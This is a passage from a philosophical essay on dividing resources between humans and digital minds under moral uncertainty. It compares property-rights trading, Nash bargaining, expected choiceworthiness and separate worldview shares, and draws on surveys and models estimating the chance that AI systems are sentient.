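In the test case, the biological-only view's 40% of resources goes to humans. A larger human share would be worse on the inclusive view and a smaller one would be worse on the biological-only view, so no trade would benefit both. Humans therefore keep 40% even if they would be almost fully satisfied with much less. MMT leads to Proportionality unless a trade would benefit both sides.

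Lloyd argues that moral uncertainty resembles the economic problem of scarcity, since a donor with unlimited money could fund the top cause under every moral theory as generously as it deserved. Societies often deal with scarcity by assigning property and allowing trade, so he proposes a property-rights approach that does the same for moral theories.

Property can include time as well as money. Lloyd's example is Kathleen, who must choose a career and a charity. One of her theories favors donations to global health, and the other favors having people like her work on climate research. Each theory has a share of her working life and her savings. The global health theory can trade some of its working hours to the climate theory for money. Kathleen then does more climate research than her credence in the climate theory alone would suggest and gives all her donations to global health.

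The trade can fail if the goods come only in large units. If climate research requires a full career, the climate side needs all of Kathleen's working hours, and it may not have enough to trade for them. She might then work in software and divide her donations in proportion to her credence in each view. Similarly, a view with a small share of the world's resources might not be able to trade for a whole planet, even if a planet is the only thing that has value on that view.

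Lloyd sets prices with Position Maximin, a rule that doesn't require every theory to rank gambles by their expected value. The Nash solution does require this, and some plausible theories rank gambles differently. A theory might give extra weight to the worst possible outcome, or hold that risk changes what kind of act someone is performing. Kaczmarek and colleagues keep the Nash solution and limit MMT to theories whose scores have a suitable numerical structure.

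Ownership works less neatly when the options cannot be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues then give each theory a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to your credence, and let the theories make deals before the draw. They apply this to the flood that threatens giraffes in one mineshaft and canaries in another. One theory values all the animals equally, and the other values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe:

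| Option | Animals equal | Giraffes count more |
|---|---|---|
| Save the 10 giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the 20 canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft, saving some of each | 16 | 8 |

With equal credences, a coin toss between the two theories' top-ranked options is worth 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. An agreement to block neither shaft is better on both theories.

When there is no such compromise, the method chooses by lottery. In the trolley case, someone with 10% credence in pushing the man would have a 10% chance of doing it. The three authors disagree about whether this is acceptable, so they offer a second version, in which you take the option the lottery would be most likely to select. In the test case, if the only options were to allow or ban digital minds, the first version of MMT would give a 40% chance of a ban, while the second would allow them.

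Under these rules, MMT's division of resources depends on whether the choice is treated as divisible. Suppose that human welfare is satiable, *K* is a million, and the only options are Shulman and Bostrom's three policies. MMT treats this as an indivisible choice, so the two sides face the same lottery between policies A and B as the delegates in the moral parliament. Both prefer policy C to that lottery, so humans get 0.01%. If the resources can be divided in any proportion, MMT gives humans 40%. Policy C is still available, and its value on each view is unchanged, but the biological-only side can now fall back on property instead of a lottery.

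Defenders of MMT could say that people should treat resources as divisible whenever they are. That is sensible, but the human share would then depend on whether the law or technology allows a finer division.

### Trading nearby resources for distant ones

With one pool of identical resources, MMT cannot get from a 40% human share to policy C, however satiable human welfare is. But if different resources matter under different views, trade is possible. Ord's *Moral Trade* uses "moral trade" to mean an exchange after which people with different moral views each think their own view is better satisfied.

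Suppose that nearby resources, such as those of the solar system, are 0.01% of the total. The biological-only view puts 90% of its value on nearby resources and 10% on distant ones, perhaps because people alive today could use the nearby resources but will never reach the distant ones. The inclusive view counts only the quantity of resources, since a computer can run as well in one galaxy as in another. Both views value resources linearly within each pool. Each view starts with a share of both pools equal to its credence, which is 40% for the biological-only view and 60% for the inclusive view.

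| | Nearby resources for humans | Distant resources for humans | Value on the biological-only view | Share of all resources for digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 40% | 40% | 0.40 | 60% |
| After the trade | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 99.99% |

The inclusive side gives up its nearby resources, which are 0.006% of all resources, and receives about 40% of the total in return. The biological-only side more than doubles the value it had, because it gives up only 0.04 units of value and receives 0.54, even though the quantities traded look absurdly unequal.

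The complete swap is also the Nash solution, and neither side needs to know *K*. The gains are 0.5 and 0.3999, so their product is about 0.200. If humans also kept 1% of the distant resources, the gains would be 0.501 and 0.3899, and the product would fall to about 0.195.

The final division matches policy C, with humans getting 0.01% and digital minds the rest. Here the compromise arises because different places matter under different moral views, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's version seems to rely on diminishing returns. With these values, any credence in the biological-only view from about 0.02% to 82% leads to the same division.

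The outcome depends much more on how strongly the biological-only view favors nearby resources. At the original credences, humans give up all distant resources only if nearby ones account for more than about 57% of the total value under that view. If nearby resources account for 50%, humans get all of them plus 10% of the distant ones, or about 10% of all resources. If the biological-only view, like the other view, values resources only by quantity, there is nothing to trade and humans keep 40%.

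Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay on how people with different values might reach a very good future, describes a similar deal in which people with fairly ordinary moral views turn the Milky Way into their utopia and total utilitarians take all the other galaxies. Each group gets a future close to the best it can imagine, even if one is a small minority. Forethought also expects opportunities for trade between people who want resources soon and people who don't mind waiting, or between people with different attitudes to unavoidable risks.

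Another option is to use the same resources to satisfy both views. In Forethought's example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could agree to create beings with plenty of both. A biological-only view places no value on digital lives in themselves, but it does value what digital minds might do for humans. Both views would therefore have reason to support creating a digital mind that enjoys its life while working on human diseases.

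Forethought is much less optimistic about trade between views on which value is linear in resources and doesn't depend on where or when those resources become available. If each view calls for one very particular use of matter and energy, a compromise can hardly do better than dividing the resources. Views that seem similar can also have little to trade. Two people who care about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Someone who wants to fill distant galaxies with humans and someone who wants to fill them with digital minds face the same difficulty.

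The timing of the deal also matters. Many people today would be satisfied with a good life and would care little about owning a galaxy, but once they are extremely rich, their remaining wants may be for things without diminishing returns. In the test case with worst outcomes as the disagreement point, humans get 0.66% if the deal is made while their welfare is satiable and 40% if it is made once their welfare is linear. *Convergence and Compromise* mostly imagines bargaining before widespread space settlement, when people would be trading claims to resources that nobody has reached yet.

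When real groups bargain, one side can improve its position by threatening to make the world worse for the other. Imaginary bargaining can assume there are no such threats. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat them unless Bob gives her resources. A group that didn't care about the suffering of digital minds could make the same kind of threat against a group that did. Suppose threats that are carried out use 1% of all resources. They would reduce the value of the future by at most two percentage points if harms matter no more than benefits, but could make the whole future worse than nothing if harms matter 100 times as much.

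### Extreme stakes

Nash bargaining resists fanaticism because it is scale-invariant. Multiplying every score on the inclusive view by a million raises every possible deal's Nash product by the same factor, a million to the power *p*, so the same deal wins. Amplified theories also gain no extra influence. With linear welfare and worst outcomes as the disagreement point, an amplified biological-only theory counts as an ordinary part of the 0.4 credence in the biological-only view, and the human share stays at 40%.

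Like rescaling, the rule ignores stakes even when they seem relevant. With linear welfare, it takes 60% of all resources away from humans even if digital minds are only 1% more efficient.

Nor is the rule completely immune to fanaticism. A view with very low credence can still get everything it wants if the disagreement point is bad enough for its rival. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an exact condition for two theories that disagree about two options. Call the likelier theory 1 and the less likely one 2. Nash bargaining selects theory 2's favorite outright if:

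(credence in 2 / credence in 1) > (*L*₁ / *G*₁) × (*G*₂ / *L*₂)

By each theory's own standards, *L* is the loss from choosing the other theory's favorite instead of its own, and *G* is how much better theory 2's favorite is than the disagreement point. The condition is easiest to meet if *G*₁ is very large, because theory 1's negotiator would then accept almost anything to avoid a breakdown.

Suppose you have 99% credence in the biological-only view and 1% in the inclusive view, and that welfare is linear. On the biological-only view, humans having everything is worth 1, humans having nothing is worth 0, and failed talks are worth −100 because they lead to a war that leaves survivors in severe misery. On the inclusive view, failure is exactly as bad as humans getting everything. The left side of the condition is then 0.0101 and the right side is 0.01, so digital minds get all the resources.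 If failure is instead worth −50 on the biological-only view, humans get 49%. If it is worth 0, they get 99%.

The biological-only view loses because its negotiator is desperate, and *K* plays no part in this result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that a weak bargaining position explains the outcome but doesn't make it more acceptable to someone who dislikes fanaticism. They also describe a similar result that arises when the disagreement point is so good for the unlikely theory that its negotiator rejects everything close to what the likely theory favors. MMT prevents both results when resources are divisible, because owning a share in proportion to credence is neither catastrophic for the likely view nor a windfall for the unlikely one.

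### A fair share or a weighted coin

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main doubts about Nash bargaining concern how it handles risk. Maximizing the weighted product of gains is the same as maximizing the credence-weighted average of their logarithms. Logarithms rise ever more slowly, so an extra unit of gain counts for less on a view that has already gained a lot. This makes the method risk-averse about which moral theory is true.

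But it is not cautious in the same way about ordinary chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare two acts, given equal credence in two theories and a fair coin toss:

| Act | Heads: theory 1, theory 2 | Tails: theory 1, theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| *b* | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

If the scores are comparable, MEC ranks the acts equally, since both average 1.5. Nash bargaining first averages over the coin toss within each theory. Act *a* then scores 1.5 on both theories, while *b* scores 2 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2. With zero as the disagreement point, the weighted products are 1.5 for *a* and about 1.41 for *b*. Nash bargaining therefore ranks *a*, where the coin toss determines which theory does well, above *b*, which favors theory 1 for certain.

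If both views are linear, giving humans 40% of the resources is exactly as good under Nash bargaining as tossing a weighted coin that gives them a 40% chance of everything and a 60% chance of nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a charitable budget would be just as happy to toss a coin for all of it. Very few people would be if the world's resources were at stake. A possible defense is that if many donors each tossed a coin, their combined spending would still be divided. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this solves a coordination problem rather than a moral uncertainty problem, and it doesn't help when the division happens only once.

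They conclude that MEC handles such cases better. Either the views are not really linear, in which case MEC may recommend a split too, or splitting is no better than giving everything to one side, however attractive it seems. The first possibility is plausible for humans, because almost anyone would prefer a guaranteed 40% to a 60% chance of losing everything. But under MEC, diminishing returns justify giving humans only the resources that have a high enough expected value, which is about 0.0015% with the satiable curve. Such a small share would do little to reassure someone who dislikes the coin toss because it seems unfair to humans.

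In their 2019 preprint, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged Nash bargaining inferior to at least one version of MEC, the one that rescales views to give them an equal say. In the 2024 journal version, they regard it as an open question which of the two is better, since both avoid many of the standard objections.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that some of the objections don't apply to MMT. The version that follows the lottery's most probable result never requires a coin toss, except perhaps to break a tie. Divisible resources don't require a lottery, because each side can spend what it owns. Linear negotiators would be indifferent between keeping their shares and exchanging them for a fair lottery, and under MMT they make a deal only if both sides gain, so humans keep their 40%.

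Ownership also leaves people some freedom that MEC may not. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who is confident that he may spend his savings on a car but gives some credence to a demanding theory that requires him to donate them. Donating is certain to be permissible, so MEC seems to require it. MMT requires him to donate only in proportion to his credence in the demanding theory, and permits him to give more. Likewise, if the biological-only view permits humans to keep their resources but doesn't hold that they should, MMT allows any human share from 0 to 40% at the test case's credences.

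Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objections does apply to MMT: the result can depend on whether you treat several decisions separately or as one.

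## Whether doubt about digital sentience counts as factual or moral uncertainty

Bargaining and property rules both divide resources among moral views, so the result depends on what counts as a separate view. So far, the biological-only view has included both the factual claim that digital minds feel nothing and the moral claim that their feelings don't count. You could give the factual claim its own share of resources, as if it were a moral theory. Or you could treat doubt about it as ordinary factual uncertainty, using expected value to work out what each moral theory recommends and dividing resources only among the moral theories.

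### The same doubts, divided differently

Suppose the test case's credences break down as follows. You have 20% credence in the view that only biological humans count morally, and 80% in impartial concern for welfare, the view that a given amount of welfare matters equally whoever has it. Whichever moral view is right, you think there is a 75% chance that digital minds are sentient, meaning that they can have good or bad experiences.

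| Position | Credence | Best use of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Only biological humans count | 0.2 | Humans |
| All welfare counts, and digital minds feel nothing | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | Humans |
| All welfare counts, and digital minds are sentient | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | Digital minds |

If welfare is linear and each position gets a share equal to its credence, humans get 40%, as before. If you instead account for the factual uncertainty within each moral theory, there are only two shares. On the impartial view, a unit of resources produces an expected 0.75 × 1,000 = 750 units of good if it goes to digital minds and 1 unit if it goes to humans. That view's entire 80% share therefore goes to digital minds, and humans get 20%.

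The gap is much wider if sentience is unlikely. At a 1% chance, the two positions that favor humans have a combined credence of 0.992, so giving each position a separate share leaves humans with 99.2%. But on the impartial view, digital minds still have the higher expected value, because 0.01 × 1,000 is 10, so accounting for the doubt about sentience within each theory gives humans only 20%.

If the chance of sentience is *s*, humans get 1 − 0.8*s* of the resources under separate shares. If the question is instead settled within the theories, humans get 20% when *s* is above 1/*K* and everything when it is below. When *K* is 1,000, lowering *s* from 0.11% to 0.09% raises the human share from 20% to 100%. This is a limited form of fanaticism, because expected value can commit the impartial view's 80% to an unlikely possibility but doesn't affect the other 20%.

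Humans sometimes do better when resources are allocated by expected value than when they are divided into separate shares. If digital minds are only 1.3 times as efficient as humans, a 75% chance of sentience gives them an expected value of 0.975 per unit of resources, compared with 1 for humans. Humans then get everything, whereas they would get 40% under separate shares.

Under MEC with a shared unit, it makes no difference whether doubt about digital sentience counts as factual or moral. The expected value of giving digital minds everything is 0.8 × 0.75 × 1,000 = 600 either way. The classification matters for methods that treat moral doubt differently from factual doubt. In a moral parliament voting between policies A and B, with a 1% chance of sentience, 80 out of 100 delegates would support giving digital minds everything if they represented only moral theories, but fewer than one in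 100 would if they also represented positions on sentience.

If human welfare is satiable, the choice between treating doubt about digital sentience as factual or moral uncertainty can greatly change humans' share of resources but have little effect on their welfare. Under Nash bargaining with worst outcomes as the disagreement point, treating it as factual uncertainty within each moral theory cuts the human share from 0.66% to 0.25%. At a 1% chance of sentience, it cuts the share from 55% to 0.34%, but human welfare falls only from 99% to 94% of its maximum.

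### Where existing methods draw the line

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining model puts factual doubt inside the moral theories, so Nash bargaining produces caution about which theory is right but not about ordinary chance. Treating the 25% chance that machines feel nothing as factual doubt removes this caution. With linear welfare and worst outcomes as the disagreement point, this change cuts the human share from 40% to 20%, although neither the machines nor your beliefs have changed.

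However, their insect example doesn't follow this model. Heiyau devotes her life to insects, though she thinks they probably feel nothing. She is sympathetic to anti-speciesism, the view that species makes no moral difference in itself, and her doubt is about whether insects are sentient. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt analyze cases like hers by giving a very low credence, such as 1%, to a separate moral theory on which helping insects is massively more choiceworthy. Under their model, she should instead ask what anti-speciesism recommends given a small chance that insects are sentient.

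The split could be very different depending on whether doubt about sentience is treated as moral or factual. Suppose someone has 80% credence in anti-speciesism and thinks there is a 1% chance that insects feel anything. With linear returns and worst outcomes as the disagreement point, Nash bargaining gives insects 0.8% of their resources if the doubt is treated as moral, with separate theories for each view of insect sentience. If the doubt is treated as factual, the huge number of insects outweighs the 1% chance, and insects get 80%. In this example, most of the method's resistance to fanaticism comes from treating a factual doubt as a moral one.

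The example of Abdullah, the charity fund manager, is a clearer case of moral uncertainty, because everyone involved agrees that rats are sentient and the only question is whether their sentience matters.

Coefficient Giving also draws the line between factual and moral uncertainty in two places. Its worldviews combine factual beliefs with values, so a belief about machine sentience could help define one. But its main argument for separate shares, incommensurability, concerns disagreements about values, which more information can't settle. That argument supports a share for people who think only humans matter, but not obviously for people who care about all welfare and doubt that machines have any. Coefficient Giving earlier handled that kind of doubt about animals with ordinary expected value reasoning.

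Some philosophers think the distinction matters even more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Brian Hedden as defending the view that what you ought to do can depend on your uncertainty about facts but not on your uncertainty about morality. On this view, there is no reason to divide resources according to moral credences. You should give digital minds everything if impartial concern is correct and humans everything if the human-only view is correct, even if you can't tell which it is. The 75% factual credence would still matter, but the 20% and 80% moral credences would not.

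### Reasons to treat sentience as an ordinary fact

Two people with identical values can disagree about whether a machine feels anything. Their disagreement is factual, so the right evidence would settle it, and they don't need a fair compromise between moral views. If they care equally about all welfare, they should maximize expected welfare given what they know. By that standard, giving humans 40% of resources instead of 20% lowers expected welfare by a quarter, from about 600 to about 450.

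Consistency also counts against separate shares. Suppose you were certain that digital minds are sentient but thought there was a 25% chance that they are half as efficient as humans and a 75% chance that they are 1,000 times as efficient. On the impartial view, resources would again be best spent on humans in the first case and digital minds in the second. Nearly everyone would average the two possibilities, which gives about 750, rather than treat "digital minds are inefficient" as a moral theory with its own share. That average is almost exactly the figure for uncertain sentience. It is hard to see why a 25% chance of insentience should double the human share if a 25% chance of inefficiency doesn't increase it.

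Someone could object that the ordinary attitude to risk is wrong for a decision this large. Taking risks works well over many independent bets because the losses and gains average out. But if one copy of a digital mind feels nothing, all the copies feel nothing, so funding a trillion copies instead of one doesn't spread the risk. In the test case, there is a 25% chance that 80% of all resources do no good.

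That is a strong objection to maximizing expected welfare, but it doesn't make sentience a moral question, because an impartial view can also be cautious about facts. For example, it might rank outcomes by the logarithm of total welfare, so that each doubling is equally valuable. With a 75% chance of sentience, it would then do best to give humans about 25% of its own resources, or 20% of the total. Adding the 20% from the human-only view brings the human share back to 40%. If the impartial view's division takes into account the 20% that humans already have, it adds only enough to bring them to 25% of the total.

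Much of the disagreement about classification is therefore about how much risk to take. Someone who wants to protect humans from a mistake about machine sentience can say so and explain how cautious they want to be. Calling the doubt moral builds in a particular amount of caution without justifying it.

### Reasons to treat it as a separate worldview

One reason for separate shares is that theories of consciousness might not be comparable. *From cacophony to hierarchy* sorts the major theories by whether they hold that consciousness depends on behavior, computation, physical causal structure, the organization of a living organism, or an organism's interaction with its environment. Two theories may both imply that a system is conscious but differ on whether each conversation with it has its own subject, and so on how much welfare the same chips support.

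This makes *K* difficult to define, and averaging over several theories may require a common unit of experience that none of them provides. The problem arises mainly when comparing theories on which machines do have experiences, because a machine that feels nothing has zero welfare in any unit. A common scale therefore matters least for the doubt about whether machines feel anything, which accounts for half of the biological-only view's credence.

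A better reason is that the question may be partly about values. One response in Caviola and Saad's survey was that there may be no fact of the matter about whether digital minds are possible, or that our way of thinking about the issue is defective. If consciousness is a loose cluster of abilities and machines have only some of them, two people could agree about everything a machine does and how it works, yet disagree about whether it suffers, and no experiment would settle their disagreement. Deciding which abilities are worth caring about would be much like deciding whether animals matter.

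*From cacophony to hierarchy* mentions the possibility that there is no fact of the matter about digital sentience, but sets it aside. It also excludes views that deny any discoverable link between physical organization and experience. These exclusions are sensible for a method of assessing evidence, but they mean the resulting probabilities don't cover either kind of doubt.

Most of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that a system could have welfare without experience, for example because it has goals that can succeed or fail. Caviola and Saad think the respondents may have underappreciated the arguments that it could. You couldn't find out whether a machine's unfelt goals matter just by learning more about how it works.

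These points justify a separate share only for the part of the doubt that is about values. Suppose a fifth of the 25% doubt in the test case is about values. Humans then get 20% from the human-only view and another 4% (0.8 × 5%) from people who are otherwise impartial but don't count what machines have as feeling, for a total of 24%. The total would reach 40% only if all of the doubt were about values.

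### What surveys and models say about the odds

The remaining reason for separate shares is that nobody has a reliable estimate of *s*, so it seems reckless to base an expected-value calculation on *s*. Recent surveys and models confirm that the estimates are fragile.

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Respondents gave a mean probability of 86% (median 90%) that digital minds are possible in principle, and the most common answer was 100%. Their median estimate of the chance that someone will have created one was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. These questions covered only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

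Estimates varied widely with expertise. For 2040, the median was 50.5% among digital minds researchers, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, so their median is weak evidence.

A larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, also published in 2025, covered 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, according to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the AI researchers' median estimates were a 1% chance that AI with subjective experience already existed in 2024, a 25% chance that it would exist by 2034, and a 70% chance by 2100. Both groups' median estimates reached 50% around 2050, as did the median in the smaller survey of people who had thought more about digital minds.

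In a 2026 survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, mainly about infant consciousness, respondents chose which groups contain some conscious members. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that 6% selected current AI systems and 39% selected future ones. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities that AI is conscious. The question had no "unsure" option, so someone who thought future AI had a 40% chance of being conscious might reasonably have left it unselected.

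The test case depends on how likely it is that the machines competing for resources are sentient, and none of these surveys measures exactly that. Answers to the timing questions can be too low, because they include the chance that a catastrophe or a ban prevents anyone from creating digital minds. Answers about possibility in principle can be too high, because some kind of digital mind could be possible even if the efficient machines that people actually build feel nothing.

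Rethink Priorities instead tried to estimate consciousness from evidence about particular systems. The model in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* covers 13 "stances", which range from scientific theories to looser ideas such as judging a system by its similarity to living things. It works roughly as follows:

1. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each of 206 indicators, such as representing itself or solving unfamiliar puzzles.
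2. The model starts from a prior, the probability of consciousness before considering the evidence, and updates it separately for each stance.
3. It averages the results, giving more weight to stances that a group of 13 consciousness experts found more plausible.

With a prior of one in six, the median result was 8% for leading language models from 2024, 49% for chickens, 85% for humans and 0.6% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The result for the language models ranged from 2% to 57%, depending on the stance. A stance that emphasizes cognitive complexity gave the highest figure. Two stances gave the lowest, including one that emphasizes similarity to living things.

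The developers don't endorse the 8%, mainly because it depends so much on the prior, which they chose to make differences between systems easy to see. They are more confident in the direction of the evidence, which was about 0.43 times as likely if the 2024 models were conscious as if they were not. It therefore counted against consciousness, but not decisively. With that ratio, a prior of 50% falls to about 30%, and a prior of 90% falls to about 79%.

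*From cacophony to hierarchy* (September 2026) uses a similar method with its own classification of theories. Its illustrative results for current language models range from below 1% to roughly 80%. These results depend as much on how you divide your credence among the theories as on how you interpret the evidence. The range shows how sensitive the model is to its assumptions and isn't an estimate of how likely these systems are to be conscious.

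### How much the estimates matter

The table applies some of these figures to the test case, keeping 80% credence in impartial concern, linear welfare and a *K* of 1,000. The figures come from different questions about different systems, so the rows show only how the result under each treatment changes with the figure used.

| Chance of sentience | Where the figure comes from | Human share, separate worldviews | Human share, settled inside the theories |
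|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Possible in principle, Caviola and Saad | 28% | 20% |
| 75% | The test case | 40% | 20% |
| 50% | Created by 2050, Caviola and Saad | 60% | 20% |
| 25% | AI researchers, by 2034 | 80% | 20% |
| 8% | 2024 language models, prior of one in six | 94% | 20% |
| 1% | AI researchers, already existing in 2024 | 99.2% | 20% |
| 0.05% | Invented, to show the threshold | 99.96% | 100% |

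Fragile estimates of sentience are a poor argument for separate shares, because separate shares make the split depend heavily on those estimates. Each ten-point increase in the chance of sentience lowers the human share by eight points. Changing only the prior in Rethink Priorities' model from one in six to 90% would cut the human share from 94% to about 36%. If expected value decides the split instead, humans get 20% under either prior.

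But the human share stays at 20% for an unattractive reason, which is that nearly all the evidence about sentience is irrelevant to it. Learning that the chance of sentience is 1% rather than 75% would be one of the most important discoveries about digital minds, yet it wouldn't change how resources are split.

The stability also depends on *K*, which is at least as uncertain as *s*. If *K* is 10 instead of 1,000, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 10%, so an 8% chance of sentience is too low and humans get everything. If sentience is settled by expected value, the split depends only on whether *s* times *K* is above or below 1. When the product is close to 1, a small error in either number can shift 80% of the world's resources.

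The choice of treatment also affects which digital minds get resources. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning AI systems. Suppose that emulations have a 90% chance of being sentient and are 100 times as efficient as humans, that AI systems have a 20% chance and are 1,000 times as efficient, and that if the AI systems are sentient, so are the emulations. In expectation, a unit of resources does 90 units of good for emulations and 200 for AI systems. If you handle doubt about sentience within each theory, the AI systems get the full 80%, although they probably aren't sentient. If you instead split resources among separate worldviews, AI systems get 16%, emulations get 56% and humans get 28%.

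## When one view regards the other's spending as harmful

In the test case, each view implies that the other's spending is wasteful at worst. But someone could believe that creating digital minds is wrong, or that many of them will suffer terribly, and so want to spend resources preventing what the inclusive view recommends. If the resources are divided between these two views, each share may be used to undo the other's work.

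### Who would object to creating digital minds

Whatever makes digital minds efficient at producing well-being could also make them efficient at producing misery. Copying a mind that suffers multiplies the suffering, and running it faster increases the suffering in each calendar year. Some digital minds might be able to feel worse pain than any animal has felt, and Shulman and Bostrom think that misery completely outside human experience may be possible. Digital suffering could therefore exceed all the suffering in the history of life on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom also expect there to be economic pressure to delete obsolete minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. If death is bad in itself, rapid turnover in a huge population would be a serious harm even if its members enjoyed their short lives.

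People with suffering-focused views, who prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness, would worry most about this. But others could also think the harms outweigh the benefits. Forethought mentions views on which there is a limit to how good the future can be but no comparable limit to how bad it can be. Some harms may also take far fewer resources to produce than any good that could make up for them.

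On asymmetric person-affecting views, we have no moral reason to create a happy person but a strong reason not to create a miserable one. Shulman and Bostrom say that people who hold these views should accept large losses for existing humans to avoid creating digital minds with enormously negative welfare. On a related view, we must keep the future's total welfare above zero but need not fill the future with happiness. Someone who holds this view might urgently want to create happy digital minds to offset suffering elsewhere.

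The philosopher Nicholas Agar has a different objection, which applies even if the digital minds would be blissful. He argues that humans have a reason not to create beings with much stronger claims to resources than their own, because humans may then be obliged to give them everything.

### How a split can waste everything

Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case called Procreation. Jane can give her savings to a fertility charity, which would lead to two extra births, or to a contraception charity, which would lead to two fewer pregnancies. She is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. If she gives half to each charity, the effects cancel out and her money is wasted. A third charity, which gives bed nets to children at risk of malaria, has some value on both theories.

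Here is an adaptation to digital minds. A fraction *d* of resources goes to creating digital minds without restriction, *s* goes to preventing their creation (it no longer stands for the chance of sentience), and *m* goes to something both sides value, such as digital minds screened to ensure that they have very good lives. The scores are the ones Kaczmarek and colleagues use for Procreation:

- **Creation view:** 10*d* − 10*s* + 3*m*
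- **Prevention view:** −10*d* + 10*s* + 3*m*

With equal credence in the two views, a proportional split puts half the resources into *d* and half into *s*, which scores 0 on both views. Putting everything into *m* scores 3 on both.

Neither side has a reason to switch to *m* unilaterally. If the creation side controls half the resources, spending them on *d* adds 5 to its score and spending them on *m* adds only 1.5, whatever the other side does. The prevention side likewise gains more from its own preferred option than from *m*. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this an Each-We Dilemma, in which each party does the best it can by its own standards, but the combined result is worse by everyone's standards than if they had cooperated. Knowing what the other side wants doesn't help unless the two can make a binding agreement.

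A literal split can even produce the worst possible outcome. In the flooded mineshafts case, dividing the bricks drowns every animal, which both views rank last of the four options. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who call this case Mining Safari, conclude that Proportionality does not account for how the separate recommendations combine.

Something similar could happen if one side created billions of digital minds and the other bought up the chips and energy those minds needed. The minds would live in deprivation, which both sides might consider worse than either creating them with enough resources or not creating them.

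In Mining Safari, the compromise of blocking neither shaft also needs fairly even credences. If the fallback is a lottery weighted by credence, both sides prefer the compromise only when credence in the view that values all the animals equally is between 40% and 60%.

### When the majority stops accepting the shared option

Suppose the credences are 60% in the creation view and 40% in the prevention view, as in the test case. A proportional split scores 2 on the creation view and −2 on the prevention view. Putting everything into *m* still scores 3 on each, so it is better on both views.

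If the majority view has credence *c*, a proportional split scores 10*c* − 10(1 − *c*), or 20*c* − 10, on that view. Putting everything into *m* scores 3, so the proportional split scores higher when *c* is above 65%.

The two sides can still make a smaller deal. With a 70% majority, the minority's 30% cancels out an equal amount of the majority's spending. If both sides move those amounts to *m*, the remaining spending has the same net effect as before, and both scores rise by 1.8.

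Bargaining may also get a majority below 65% a better deal than putting everything into *m*. Moral Marketplace Theory (MMT), which selects the deal with the largest unweighted product of gains, puts everything into *m* only up to a credence of about 54.5%. At 60%, it puts 88% into *m* and 12% into *d*, which scores about 3.8 on the creation view and 1.4 on the prevention view.

The harm makes it easier to agree on *m*. If each view were indifferent to the other's favorite spending, an even split would be worth 5 to each side, and neither would accept *m*, which is worth only 3. With two sides and no harm, both would accept *m* only if it were at least half as good as each side's favorite.

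Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes the same problem that Jane's two theories have, but in a larger group and without any harm involved. A million people each own a galaxy. Each values simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as a good that everyone cares about, such as flourishing civilizations. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as their own galaxy could provide, so everyone considers the result 1,000 times better than if they had all run simulations. But each would prefer to keep running simulations while the others switch.

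Neither kind of deal works if the parties have no goals in common. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that people who want to reduce suffering may do better by trading with people with other values than by fighting for total control, and that compromise should produce gains unless the two sets of values are complete opposites. In the adaptation, removing *m* would make them complete opposites.

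### Humans as the shared option

Human welfare could be what both sides value. Suppose welfare is linear, the efficiency ratio *K* is 1,000, and the 40% credence in the biological-only view belongs instead to a prevention view, which counts human welfare as usual but holds that each unit of resources for digital minds does 1,000 units of harm. Suppose also that each unit spent on prevention stops one unit's worth of creation.

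Without a deal, 60% of resources go to creation, 40% go to prevention and humans get nothing. The prevention spending cancels out an equal amount of creation spending. If both sides give those resources to humans instead, humans get 80% and the number of digital minds stays the same. Both sides gain 0.8 units. Almost no other division would be better for both sides than no deal, so MMT gives humans 80%, twice their share in the original test case. A moral parliament that could propose any division would also settle on about 80%, because each side values the imagined lottery the same as the proportional split.

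Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) gives humans nothing. Each unit spent on digital minds has an expected value of 600 − 400 = 200, compared with 1 for humans. If the credences were reversed, MEC would allocate everything to prevention and humans would still get nothing.

The 80% figure depends heavily on how effective prevention is. If a unit spent on prevention stops only half a unit of creation, the same kind of deal gives humans about 60%.

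### How the methods respond to extreme harm

The table shows the methods' results for the adaptation with *d*, *s* and *m*, at 60% credence in the creation view. The last column shows the results if every score on the prevention view is multiplied by ten.

| Method | Spending | Creation view's score | Prevention view's score | Spending if prevention scores are ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
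| MEC | All *m* | 3 | 3 | All *s* |
| My Favourite Theory | All *d* | 10 | −10 | Unchanged |
| Separate buckets | 60% *d*, 40% *s* | 2 | −2 | Unchanged |
| Parliament choosing among *d*, *s* and *m* | All *m* | 3 | 3 | Unchanged |
| MMT | 88% *m*, 12% *d* | 3.8 | 1.4 | Unchanged |

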